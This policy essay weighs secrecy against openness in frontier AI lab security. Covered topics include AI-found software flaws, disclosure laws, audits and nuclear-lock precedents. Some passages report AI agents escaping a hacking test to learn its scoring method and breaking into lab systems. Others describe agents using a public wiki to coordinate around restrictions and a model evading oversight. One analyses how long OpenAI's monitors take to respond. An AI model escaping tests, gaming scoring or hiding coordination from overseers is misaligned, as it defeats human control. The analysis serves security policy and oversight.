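One example of a hard barrier is that Linux can load its core code at a random location in memory when it starts, so an attacker who has found a way to alter memory doesn't know where to aim. This works much like a cipher, because anyone can read how it works and only the location is secret. Mythos Preview got past it several times by finding a second flaw that revealed the location. A hidden design is closer to the kind of protection that is merely tedious to get past, because learning the design takes work, but once it is known it no longer stops anyone.

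Figures for another operating system, OpenBSD, give a rough idea of how cheap the work has become. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD's public source code about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

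If hiding the source code made such a search ten times as expensive, it would cost $200,000, a fifth of what RAND assumes a criminal syndicate or industrial spy will spend on one operation at SL3. In Park and Park's model, a cost that small would hardly deter anyone who wants a frontier model's weights.

### What machines found at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test. They got into the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning the test's scoring method, which was itself a hidden design.

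Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the agents had combined previously unknown security flaws with user account credentials that had leaked onto the internet. OpenAI stated that Astra was not involved, so the break-in didn't depend on the models that later defeated Zero Energy.

The leaked credentials are more ordinary, and perhaps matter more to other companies. The owner can quickly replace a leaked credential, but only after learning of the leak. A company that leaves a working password somewhere public is relying on nobody finding it, even if it never chose to. People rarely have the patience to search everywhere for such mistakes, but hundreds of AI agents can search at once.

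Other models, including some from Google, Anthropic and Meta, reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Hiding the design of a defense doesn't help against an intruder who can log in with exposed credentials.

Brockman argues that defenders can use AI to find the same mistakes first. After the incident, he asked a publicly available OpenAI model to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. The site is very simple, many of the problems were probably harmless on their own, and Brockman's company sells the model. Still, few people would have paid an expert to do this kind of check.

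### Cal.com and NHS England close their code

Some organizations have responded to AI by hiding designs that used to be public. In April 2026, the scheduling software company Cal.com announced that it would stop publishing the code it runs for customers, which had been public for five years. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He wrote that attackers used to need years of experience and a lot of time to find flaws, but that they can now point an AI at public code and have it search systematically. He compared publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault."

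Pumfleet admitted that closing the code was "not a perfect solution" and hoped to reverse the decision one day, but on LinkedIn he said that "open source is dead," according to FOSS Force. Cal.com still publishes a separate version for hobbyists.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, followed within weeks. Researchers with access to Mythos Preview had warned it that the model could expose "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in commonly used software, according to HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears*. On April 29, as a precaution, NHS England told staff to make its public code private by default by May 11. OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) recorded no actual harm.

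The two decisions have a reasonable basis. Flaws that survived for decades in public code are now easy to find, and a small organization may not be able to fix them as fast as attackers find them. Code on a company's own servers is also harder to reconstruct than a program that customers install, because outsiders have no compiled copy to study.

But Pumfleet's main example is weaker than it looks. He wrote that AI had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system and produced working exploits within hours. He seems to have combined two of Anthropic's results. The 27-year-old flaw is in OpenBSD and lets an attacker crash machines. The attack that gave full control of a machine, found after several hours of searching, used a 17-year-old flaw in a different system, FreeBSD. In both cases, the public code also let a friendly party find the flaw and report it.

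### What the critics answered

In *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), Terence Eden, who writes about technology and public services, argued against hiding the NHS's code. He wrote that others had already copied the code, so hiding it now would achieve little, and that closing thousands of repositories would take a lot of work. He also argued that AI tools are just as effective against closed software, because they can analyze compiled programs and probe websites.

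His point about copies is strong for code that stays the same, but the copies become less useful as programmers change the original. Cal.com had already rewritten core parts of its private code, including those for logging in and handling data, so the public version no longer matched what customers used (It's FOSS, 2026). Closing the public version therefore hid less than the announcement suggested.

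Eden's claim that AI is equally effective against closed software goes further than the evidence. Lee and colleagues showed that AI can find many flaws without source code, but they didn't measure how much better it would have done with the code. Their AI programs also had compiled copies of the software, which someone attacking a website wouldn't have.

One of the researchers who found the vulnerabilities said that closing the code would not improve security. Critics of Cal.com similarly argued that closing code loses outside help. It's FOSS pointed to the famous flaws Heartbleed and Log4Shell, which outside researchers found because they could read the code. But the OpenBSD flaw went unreported for 27 years, although the code was public the whole time. AI may strengthen the critics' argument, since a model can examine parts of a program that no volunteer would bother with.

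One critic, quoted in the forum thread *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, argued that an attacker who finds a flaw can use it only until someone repairs it, after which no attacker can use it again. Companies that depend on the same open-source program can also split the cost of searching it for flaws. If a search costs $20,000 and a hundred companies depend on the program, each could pay $200. A company that closes its code has to pay for the whole search itself.

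That argument matters less to a frontier lab than to Cal.com or the NHS. A lab has plenty of computing power and may have stronger models than any outsider. Brockman writes that OpenAI already uses its models to check changes to its code and to look continuously for ways into its systems. It can do this without publishing the code. Outside testers could still help by asking questions that the lab's staff and models had not considered.

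### Why slow repairs hurt a hidden design

The critics are right that defenders have AI too, but equal improvements on both sides can still reduce the value of secrecy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has one serious flaw. The lab has the code and needs 20 hours to find the flaw and another 48 to repair it. An attacker without the code needs 60 hours to reconstruct it and then 20 to find the flaw. Both start at the same time.

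Now suppose that AI makes searching and reconstruction ten times faster for both sides. The table shows how long an attacker could use the flaw before the lab repaired it.

| What AI speeds up | Repair complete after | Exposure if the design is hidden | Exposure if the design is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 hours | None | 48 hours |
| Searching and reconstruction | 50 hours | 42 hours | 48 hours |
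| Searching, reconstruction and repair | 6.8 hours | None | 4.8 hours |

In the second row, the attacker still needs four times as long as the lab to find the flaw, but the lab's head start has shrunk from 60 hours to six. Because a repair still takes 48 hours, hiding the design now prevents only six hours of exposure, whereas before it prevented all 48. If repairs also become ten times faster, hiding the design again prevents all of the exposure, but there is much less exposure to prevent.

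A lab can improve its position against attackers by searching a program for flaws before putting it into use. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favor defenders in the long run, once developers routinely use models to fix flaws before releasing code, but they think attackers could have the advantage until then.

In April, software owners had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic caused part of the delay by having people check the most severe reports, to avoid overwhelming volunteers. In May, Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr, discussed the problem with Cal.com's CEO at *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*. He said AI was finding bugs and writing fixes faster than people could review them, and he expected AI to take over the reviewing too.

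By the fall, the pace had increased. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Linux is open, so outsiders could contribute reports and repairs. Major technology companies were also fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in single updates, so rapid repair isn't unique to open code.

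### What attackers have done so far

The NCSC's reports don't yet show criminals using AI in the way Cal.com feared, to find new flaws in public code and attack the people who run it. In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI favored attackers because defenders couldn't yet use it as freely. But at the time, experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in repairs.

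On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI mostly gave them speed, scale and persistence. Closing source code would do little to stop such attacks, because they rely on weaknesses that attackers already know about.

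These reports cover only attacks that someone noticed. A state agency that used AI to find a new flaw would try to keep the flaw secret, so the most capable attackers may be further ahead than the NCSC's incidents suggest. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the NCSC called AISI's published results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to repair flaws within hours. Neither measure depends on secrecy. A system that nobody can reach from the internet, for example, is harder to attack even if its code is public.

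The best-supported finding is that AI has made closed programs easier to understand for attackers who can obtain a copy. A company that relies on customers being unable to read its compiled software has already lost much of that protection. Public code has let defenders use AI to find old flaws and, in the case of HAWK, to expose a weak design before anyone used it. There is much less evidence about systems that run only on a lab's own machines. Keeping their design secret probably still delays an intruder, especially if each probe risks setting off an alarm, but the delay is likely shorter than it used to be.

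None of these tests compared how the same model did against the same target with and without the target's design, so nobody can say how much secrecy still helps the defender. AISI could find out by giving the models the plans of Zero Energy in half of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol might be the best model to use, since it failed every time without them. If it succeeded with the plans, that would mean hiding them had stopped it before.

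## Who is told how the defenses work

A lab can choose how much of the design of its defenses to reveal, and to whom. Its own engineers already know much of the design, and it can show parts of it to invited testers, other labs, regulators or the public. Each audience can do something useful with what it learns, but may also leak it.

### Five audiences

| Audience | What it usually learns | What it can do |
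|---|---|---|
| Staff | The systems they build or use | Notice faults and report suspicious behavior |
| Invited testers | The design and the code | Find flaws before a thief does |
| Other labs | How attackers got in, or tried to | Look for the same attackers on their own systems |
| Regulators | Summaries, incident reports and sometimes the full security plan | Compare labs and penalize false statements |
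| The public | General rules and the kinds of attacker covered | Hold the lab to its promises |

Staff are usually the largest group that knows the details, and a lab can't operate without them. They are also the first to see when security is weaker than the lab claims. At SL3, RAND wants employees to have an easy way to report security risks to leadership. At SL4, it wants them to know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official of gaining illegitimate access to the weights.

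Other labs face many of the same attackers. OpenAI said in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that when it finds an attack on itself, such as a recent phishing campaign against its employees, it shares what it learns about the attackers' methods with other labs. Anthropic shares some of its experience through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. A lab can describe how an intruder got in without explaining the rest of its network, so such a warning gives a competitor little else of value.

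RAND accepts that labs can't responsibly explain everything to outsiders, but it wants policymakers and labs to share an understanding of how much protection particular measures provide. If a lab's security affects national security, one team's idiosyncratic view of what is safe enough can have consequences far beyond the company. Policymakers and labs can reach a shared understanding by discussing types of measures and attackers, without disclosing details such as where a lab keeps its decoys.

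### Why RAND asks for both disclosure and secrecy

At SL3, RAND recommends white-box testing by an elite outside team. The lab gives the team the design and the code, employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider, and enough money for complicated attacks. The testers can also ask for any information that would help them test another part of the system. At SL4, RAND recommends that the lab designate details of the weight security system as sensitive, store documents about it securely and discuss it only in secure places. SL4 includes the SL3 measures, so a lab at SL4 has to follow both recommendations.

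A lab can show testers how its defenses work while keeping the design secret from spies, because testers report flaws for the lab to repair, whereas spies exploit them. White-box testing applies Kerckhoffs's principle by checking whether a defense holds against people who know how it works. If it does, a leak of the design should do little damage, and keeping the design secret still gives attackers some extra work. A lab that kept the design secret without such testing wouldn't know how much damage a leak would do.

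Testing still conflicts somewhat with secrecy, because every tester is another person who could leak the design. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 500 employees know a design and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. Each outside tester has a 1 percent chance of leaking it and a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, and all these events are independent.

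| Outside testers | Chance that they find the flaw | Chance that the design leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% |
| 5 | 83% | 42% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

The first five testers greatly improve the chance of finding the flaw and add only three percentage points to the risk of a leak, because so many employees already know the design. But if only ten employees knew it, five testers would raise the risk from 1 percent to 6 percent. Few people know where a lab's decoys are, so the lab has good reason to tell its testers how the decoys work but not where they are.

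The testers' report needs even more protection than the design, since it lists the flaws they found. RAND wants any supplier that could access a lab's sensitive material to match the lab's own security. The lab could also have the testers read the code on its premises and leave the report there until it has repaired the flaws.

Labs already use several kinds of outside testers. By March 2025, OpenAI had hired the security firm SpecterOps to continuously simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It had also raised its maximum bug bounty, the reward for members of the public who report flaws, from $20,000 to $100,000. People who seek these bounties usually have to work without knowing the system's design, so they test how hard it is for an outsider to attack.

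### What the labs have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the supercomputers on which the company trained its models. It named Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosted the machines, and the software that checked identities, managed the computing work and isolated riskier tasks. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, and the permission expired after a set time. The network blocked all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. OpenAI also described AccessManager, its own program for granting permissions, which used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would give an employee the access they needed.

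OpenAI said much less about how it detected intruders. It had a "mosaic" of detection controls, but wrote that "details of these controls are intentionally withheld." It also didn't list the permitted destinations or the exceptions to its rules. It said that a leading security consultancy had tested the research environment, but didn't name the firm or give the results.

This division mostly makes sense. A spy who knows which products a lab uses can practice on copies of some of them, but thousands of other companies use the same products, and many specialists look for flaws in them. Alarms lose more of their value when attackers know about them. Withholding every test result is harder to defend, since OpenAI could have said how many serious flaws the consultancy found without describing them. OpenAI (2025) pointed to this account of its security architecture again in an update on its voluntary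 commitments for the Paris AI summit. Readers could learn from the account which measures the company had taken, but could not judge how well they worked.

Anthropic was more precise about the attackers it expected to stop. Its May 2025 account of its protections under ASL-3, the company's own security standard at the time, lists the groups the standard covered and excluded, describes six routes of attack, and names many types of control. It mentions honeypots once, without details. Anthropic said that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related roles, and listed several certifications that required outside audits. (At SL3, RAND asks for a security team of at least 5 percent of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.) Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design of the controls, but the company didn't say what they were.

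OpenAI published its next detailed account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on August 18, after the Hugging Face break-in. It described stronger isolation for programs that models write and a new system for monitoring the models themselves. Small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

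The response time is one of the few published details that could directly help an attacker. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide what to do. An intruder or a misbehaving model could have about an hour, which is plenty of time to send out a small secret. But publishing the response time also lets outsiders see that the delay may be too long and press OpenAI to shorten it.

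OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored all training and other model runs that used tools. The admission probably helped attackers little, because OpenAI had already changed the rules. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It did so within a day of reaching that conclusion, because it thought it important to be open with the public and with safety and security specialists.

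Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of security, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous capability that a model might reach. Readers learn how well Google DeepMind thinks a model with that capability should be protected, but little about the controls that would protect it.

| Account | What it gives | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Products, approval rules, the block on most outgoing traffic | Detection methods, permitted destinations, test results |
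| Anthropic, May 2025 | Attackers covered and excluded, types of control, share of staff in security | Size of the cap on outgoing data, details of decoys, audit findings |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stages of monitoring, response times, computing cost, earlier gaps | Alarm thresholds, details of the isolation software |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Recommended security level for each dangerous capability | Most details of the controls |

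The SL5 Task Force published its draft standard in full, including a list of questions it could not yet answer. Labs can still keep the systems they build to meet the standard secret, so an attacker who reads the draft learns what a very secure lab should do, but not which of those measures a particular lab has taken.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned some voluntary disclosures into legal duties. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by outsiders or insiders (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

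The company may redact text where this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or where other laws require it. It must describe and explain each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

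Under SB 53, large developers must regularly give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office must restrict these reports to staff who need them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. This is prudent, because an office that collected several labs' security plans would be an attractive target for spies.

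California's requirement to report theft of model weights has a large gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorized access to weights, or theft of them, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or meets another of the law's definitions. If a foreign agency copied a model and used it quietly for research, the lab might not have to tell California.

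The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer implements its framework or complies with it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban gives published security promises some legal weight, but someone has to learn that a promise was false before the state can penalize the developer.

### New York and the European Union

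New York's RAISE Act is similar but will not take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and approved amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required labs to "publish a redacted version" of their safety and security protocols, as *Guide to the RAISE Act* put it, and to give state officials the full version on request. This arrangement is sensible because officials could check whether a redaction hid a strong defense or a missing one. The 2026 amendments brought the act closer to California's law. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements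 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could affect how much a lab has to tell the state.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures. New York's maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's is $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that either law treats as a large developer. A lab would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

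Both state laws face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, relies more on confidential disclosure. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety and security framework and a report on each of their most advanced models. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would undermine their security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including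 the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Unlike California's rule on stolen weights, this requirement applies even if no one is hurt. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Labs are adapting their documents to these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on frontier safety laws and technical standards. It describes how the company identifies "systemic risks," the term used in EU law.

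### What secrecy can hide from the public

The main objection to this secrecy is that it hides weak security as well as strong security. A lab with excellent alarms and a lab with none can both say they are withholding the details for the sake of cybersecurity, and readers can't tell the two apart from the redactions.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of the consultancy Gladstone AI collected claims that labs were hiding serious weaknesses. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading labs. Insiders had told them during an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything the lab did. Executives at some labs had reportedly dismissed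 their own researchers' calls for better security.

Harris and Harris withheld a good deal themselves. They quoted a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as saying that legislators would be eager "to shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab might be. Harris and Harris removed the lab's name and explained that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of insecure companies, not closing the labs. Elsewhere, they replaced whole passages with asterisks. The lengths of the redactions are random, so readers can't count letters to tell whether a missing name is, say, OpenAI or Anthropic. Harris and Harris explain this method on the first page, and it works just as well when readers know about it.

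These claims should carry limited weight. Most of the sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris were arguing for much tighter security and planning for a possible government project to build superintelligence. The claim of regular theft goes far beyond the one or two leaks RAND could count from public evidence. Removing the lab's name may have protected a source or spared the lab further attacks, but it also let the lab avoid answering the charge and left every lab open to suspicion. Harris and Harris acknowledged that most US frontier labs had improved their security somewhat since the earlier investigation.

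A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government. If that is accurate, staff who knew about weaknesses couldn't easily tell the officials who needed to know. SB 53 now gives certain employees a protected way to report concerns and keeps their reports out of public records. This is useful because employees can report what a lab's official summary omits.

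Secrecy can also keep embarrassing facts from the public without keeping them from attackers. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reported that OpenAI's agents had made 15,000 edits to a German wiki, which they used as a message board for getting around restrictions. OpenAI knew about the incident, which happened in May, but declined to disclose it. Two outside researchers later found the edits by searching the internet. OpenAI had disclosed in general terms that Astra sometimes tried to evade oversight, but not this example. Anyone could already read the wiki, so it is hard to see what security OpenAI gained by keeping quiet.

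### The dispute over Anthropic's security standard

In November 2025, an outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own ASL-3 security standard, in which it had promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models ran in data centers owned by Amazon and Google, which compete with it, and Microsoft had just agreed to host them too. The critic argued that an executive at one of these companies could send an espionage team to take the weights from machines in the company's own buildings. He put the chance that any of the three would try something like this within a year at about 6 percent, but thought Anthropic had promised to withstand such an attempt.

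Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Anthropic had already said publicly that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Another employee answered that the attack fell outside the standard, which excluded "sophisticated insiders," and that people at cloud companies could count as insiders. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their own partners.

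Much of the argument was then about who counted as an "insider." The standard's list of attackers mentioned "internal employees," which the critic took to mean people who worked for Anthropic. A footnote defined sophisticated insiders as those with access, or the ability to request access, to "systems that process model weights." The critic estimated that this definition could include 2,000 to 3,000 people if it covered data center staff. The second Anthropic employee said he had understood it to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He couldn't explain the wording, even after asking colleagues, and said he would push for a clearer version.

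One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is meant to prevent Amazon's own staff from reading customers' data. The security company NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have many known ways to attack it. That fall, researchers published cheap attacks on sealed processors. The attacks targeted other systems, but they support his general point.

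The public evidence doesn't settle whether a cloud company could have taken the weights, but it does show that the standard was unclear about an important group of people. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders only in May 2025, about a week before it released the first model covered by the standard. Anthropic had published the standard, so outsiders could notice the change and argue about it, but they couldn't settle the argument because the arrangements with cloud companies were secret. Anthropic has since changed its policy, and its security must now cover insider threats.

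SB 53 was not yet in force during the dispute. If the same thing happened now, Anthropic would have to publish a justification for a material change, and could face a penalty if it had falsely claimed to meet its standard. A court would probably have to decide whether the company's reading of "insider" was reasonable and in good faith.

### Private audits with public verdicts

Independent auditors could examine a lab's defenses in private and publish only their conclusion. They could have read Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google, inspected the machines and reported whether the controls met the standard, without revealing what the agreements said. But they couldn't have decided what Anthropic had promised when it excluded insiders, so the standard has to be public and clear even if the evidence that a lab meets it stays secret.

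Anthropic already undergoes outside audits for certifications such as ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. But readers can learn little from general certifications about whether a lab could stop a state agency from stealing its weights. The public learned the result of the December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic only because people familiar with the matter spoke to a newspaper.

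How much a good verdict proves depends on how hard the auditors tried and what they examined. The experts who inspected the Skipjack cipher in secret were right that they had found no serious weakness in it, but the Clipper chip still had a serious flaw in its system for recovering keys. A useful verdict therefore needs to include:

- the standard that the auditors applied and the systems they left out;
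- the dates of the audit, and who chose and paid the auditors;
- how long they worked, and whether they had the design, the code and employee credentials;
- which kind of attacker they imitated;
- how many serious flaws they found and whether the lab had repaired them.

None of this tells a thief where the flaws were. A lab could publish it even if everything else about the audit stayed secret.

A lab could also mislead readers by choosing which verdicts to publish. Suppose readers think a lab has a 50 percent chance of having a serious flaw. Auditors always give a clean verdict when there is no flaw, and they find an existing flaw with some probability. The table shows how likely a flaw is after readers see a clean verdict. In the last column, the lab secretly commissions three independent audits and publishes a verdict only if it is clean.

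| Chance that an audit finds an existing flaw | Flaw still present after one audit, always published | Flaw still present if the lab can pick from three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 49% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% | 12% |

A weak audit barely changes the original 50 percent, and a clean verdict is almost worthless when the lab can choose which of three weak audits to publish. Even a strong audit loses much of its value if the lab can hide the others. The lab can avoid this problem by naming the auditors and the publication date before the work begins.

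The lab can also make the secret report hard to alter without detection. When the audit ends, the lab publishes a fingerprint of the full report, the same kind of short number that a sealed processor computes from its code. The lab should first add a long random string to the report, so that outsiders can't use the fingerprint to check guesses about its contents. If a regulator later obtains the report, it can recompute the fingerprint to see whether anyone has changed the text. SB 53 already requires labs to keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, and a published fingerprint would let the state check that the text is the original.

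An auditor's verdict also goes out of date. The auditors may have tested systems that the lab replaces a month later, and a new model may attract stronger attackers than the old one did. The lab could have small audits after major changes instead of one large audit a year, but each would need auditors who understand the system well enough to see what the change affects.

A bad verdict is riskier to publish, because it could invite attacks before the lab has repaired the flaws. The auditors could give the lab a fixed period for repairs, say 90 days, and then publish the verdict whether or not the lab had finished, leaving out the details of any flaw that remained. If a lab announces an audit and the deadline passes with no verdict, customers and governments have reason to suspect that the verdict was bad.

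## What rival states can show each other

If a lab's defense follows Kerckhoffs's principle, its designers have already assumed that rivals know how it works. Showing the design should therefore do little harm, even when the viewer is a rival state, from which the lab would most like to hide it. The United States faced the question of whether to show a rival how the locks on its nuclear weapons worked. Arms-control researchers have since gone further and built devices that are useful only if both sides know everything about them. Their experience mostly supports the claim that showing a design does little harm, but also shows that a detailed design can reveal other secrets.

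### Locks for the other side's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone without the code from detonating it. The United States introduced these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept bombs on allied airfields where little would have stopped a foreign pilot from using one.

The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* It had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked, since a Soviet officer who fired one without orders could have started a nuclear war. Bucknall and colleagues add that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

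The earliest weapon locks had three-digit combinations. A thief who needed ten seconds for each of the 1,000 possibilities could have tried them all in under three hours. Some later models took 12-digit codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If such a lock allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of opening it.

Some early designs also relied on obscurity. Engineers disguised the switch so nobody could tell what it did without the weapon's manual. They knew a thief might wire around the lock, so they later buried it deep inside the weapon and made the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with it. By the 1980s, specialists believed that even a national laboratory with drawings could not detonate such a weapon without the code, which is very close to what Kerckhoffs required of a cipher.

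Even so, the United States has kept the details of the later locks classified, and almost nothing about their cryptography is public. The secrecy may protect the weapon more than the lock, because once engineers had built the lock in among the warhead's other parts, detailed drawings of it would probably have shown a good deal about how Americans make warheads. A state can hide warhead designs, like model weights, without breaking Kerckhoffs's principle.

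### Why Pakistan went without

After Pakistan's military coup in 1999, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) argued that the United States had failed to extend its Cold War prudence about nuclear safety to new nuclear powers. Washington had debated sharing security techniques when Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. It debated this again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and decided not to share its nuclear weapon locks, according to a New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007).

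Many nuclear experts in the US government favored the offer because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. But State Department and other officials ruled that it would break US law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a worry that had kept the Clinton administration from sharing them with China in the early 1990s. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might hide a "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons.

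A general description of the locks would have avoided much of this. Pakistani engineers could have built their own version, without American parts they might distrust, and would have learned little about American warheads. Lewis mentions a friend who argued in 1999 for declassifying basic information about the locks for similar reasons. The legal objection might have remained, depending on how officials read the rules. Supplying a finished lock would have been worse for both countries, since Pakistan could not have been sure what was in it and the United States would have given Pakistan hardware to take apart.

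### Boxes that one side can't inspect

Rivals who agree to reduce their weapons have a similar problem with the instruments they use to check each other. Suppose a host country declares that a sealed container holds a warhead due for destruction. The inspectors want to measure the radiation coming from it, but the measurements could reveal how the host builds its warheads. An information barrier is a device, with rules for its use, that takes the measurements, keeps them hidden and shows the inspectors only whether the results match the declaration.

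The host of an arms-control inspection fears that the measuring device might store or transmit its secrets, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to give a favorable answer. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that satisfying either side alone is fairly easy. Satisfying both is much harder, because a barrier that hides the host's secrets also hides the evidence inspectors would use to judge the result.

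Testing the device isn't enough, because it could contain what Tolk (2007), of Sandia National Laboratories, warned about in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*: "hidden switches" that let a cheater make the device work correctly in tests and give false results during an inspection. The host also has to worry about subtler leaks. For example, if the device finishes sooner when the source is stronger, the inspectors can learn something about the source by timing the measurement.

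For these reasons, Tolk wanted all the source code open to inspection and every feature of the design documented. MacArthur and colleagues also say that neither side should accept a "black box," meaning any part that only the other side understands. They want documentation so complete that an independent party could build a copy. Their lists of design principles for satisfying hosts and inspectors are almost identical, and both include simplicity, open design and parts that people can fully inspect. Either side can veto the device, so a state that insisted on a secret design would probably get no device.

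### From gamma rays to a colored light

In 2007, Norway and the United Kingdom began to design an information barrier together. It was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without them had tried to collaborate on this kind of research. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country from the same design. Their later paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes a newer version that measures plutonium.

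1. Both countries agree on the design. The electronic unit consists of separate modules made from ordinary commercial components, which makes unauthorized changes easier to spot.
2. Before the measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module, and can examine the one that comes out.
3. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming through the sealed container. Each isotope, or variety of an element, gives off its own pattern of energies.
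4. The electronic unit uses the pattern to estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, and compares it with a threshold that the countries have agreed on. Plutonium for weapons contains a high share of plutonium-239.
5. A green light means that the device has found the declared material, and a red light means that it hasn't. The device then deletes the measurements.

After the inspection, the inspectors can examine every module except the one that processed the data, since it has handled the host's secrets.

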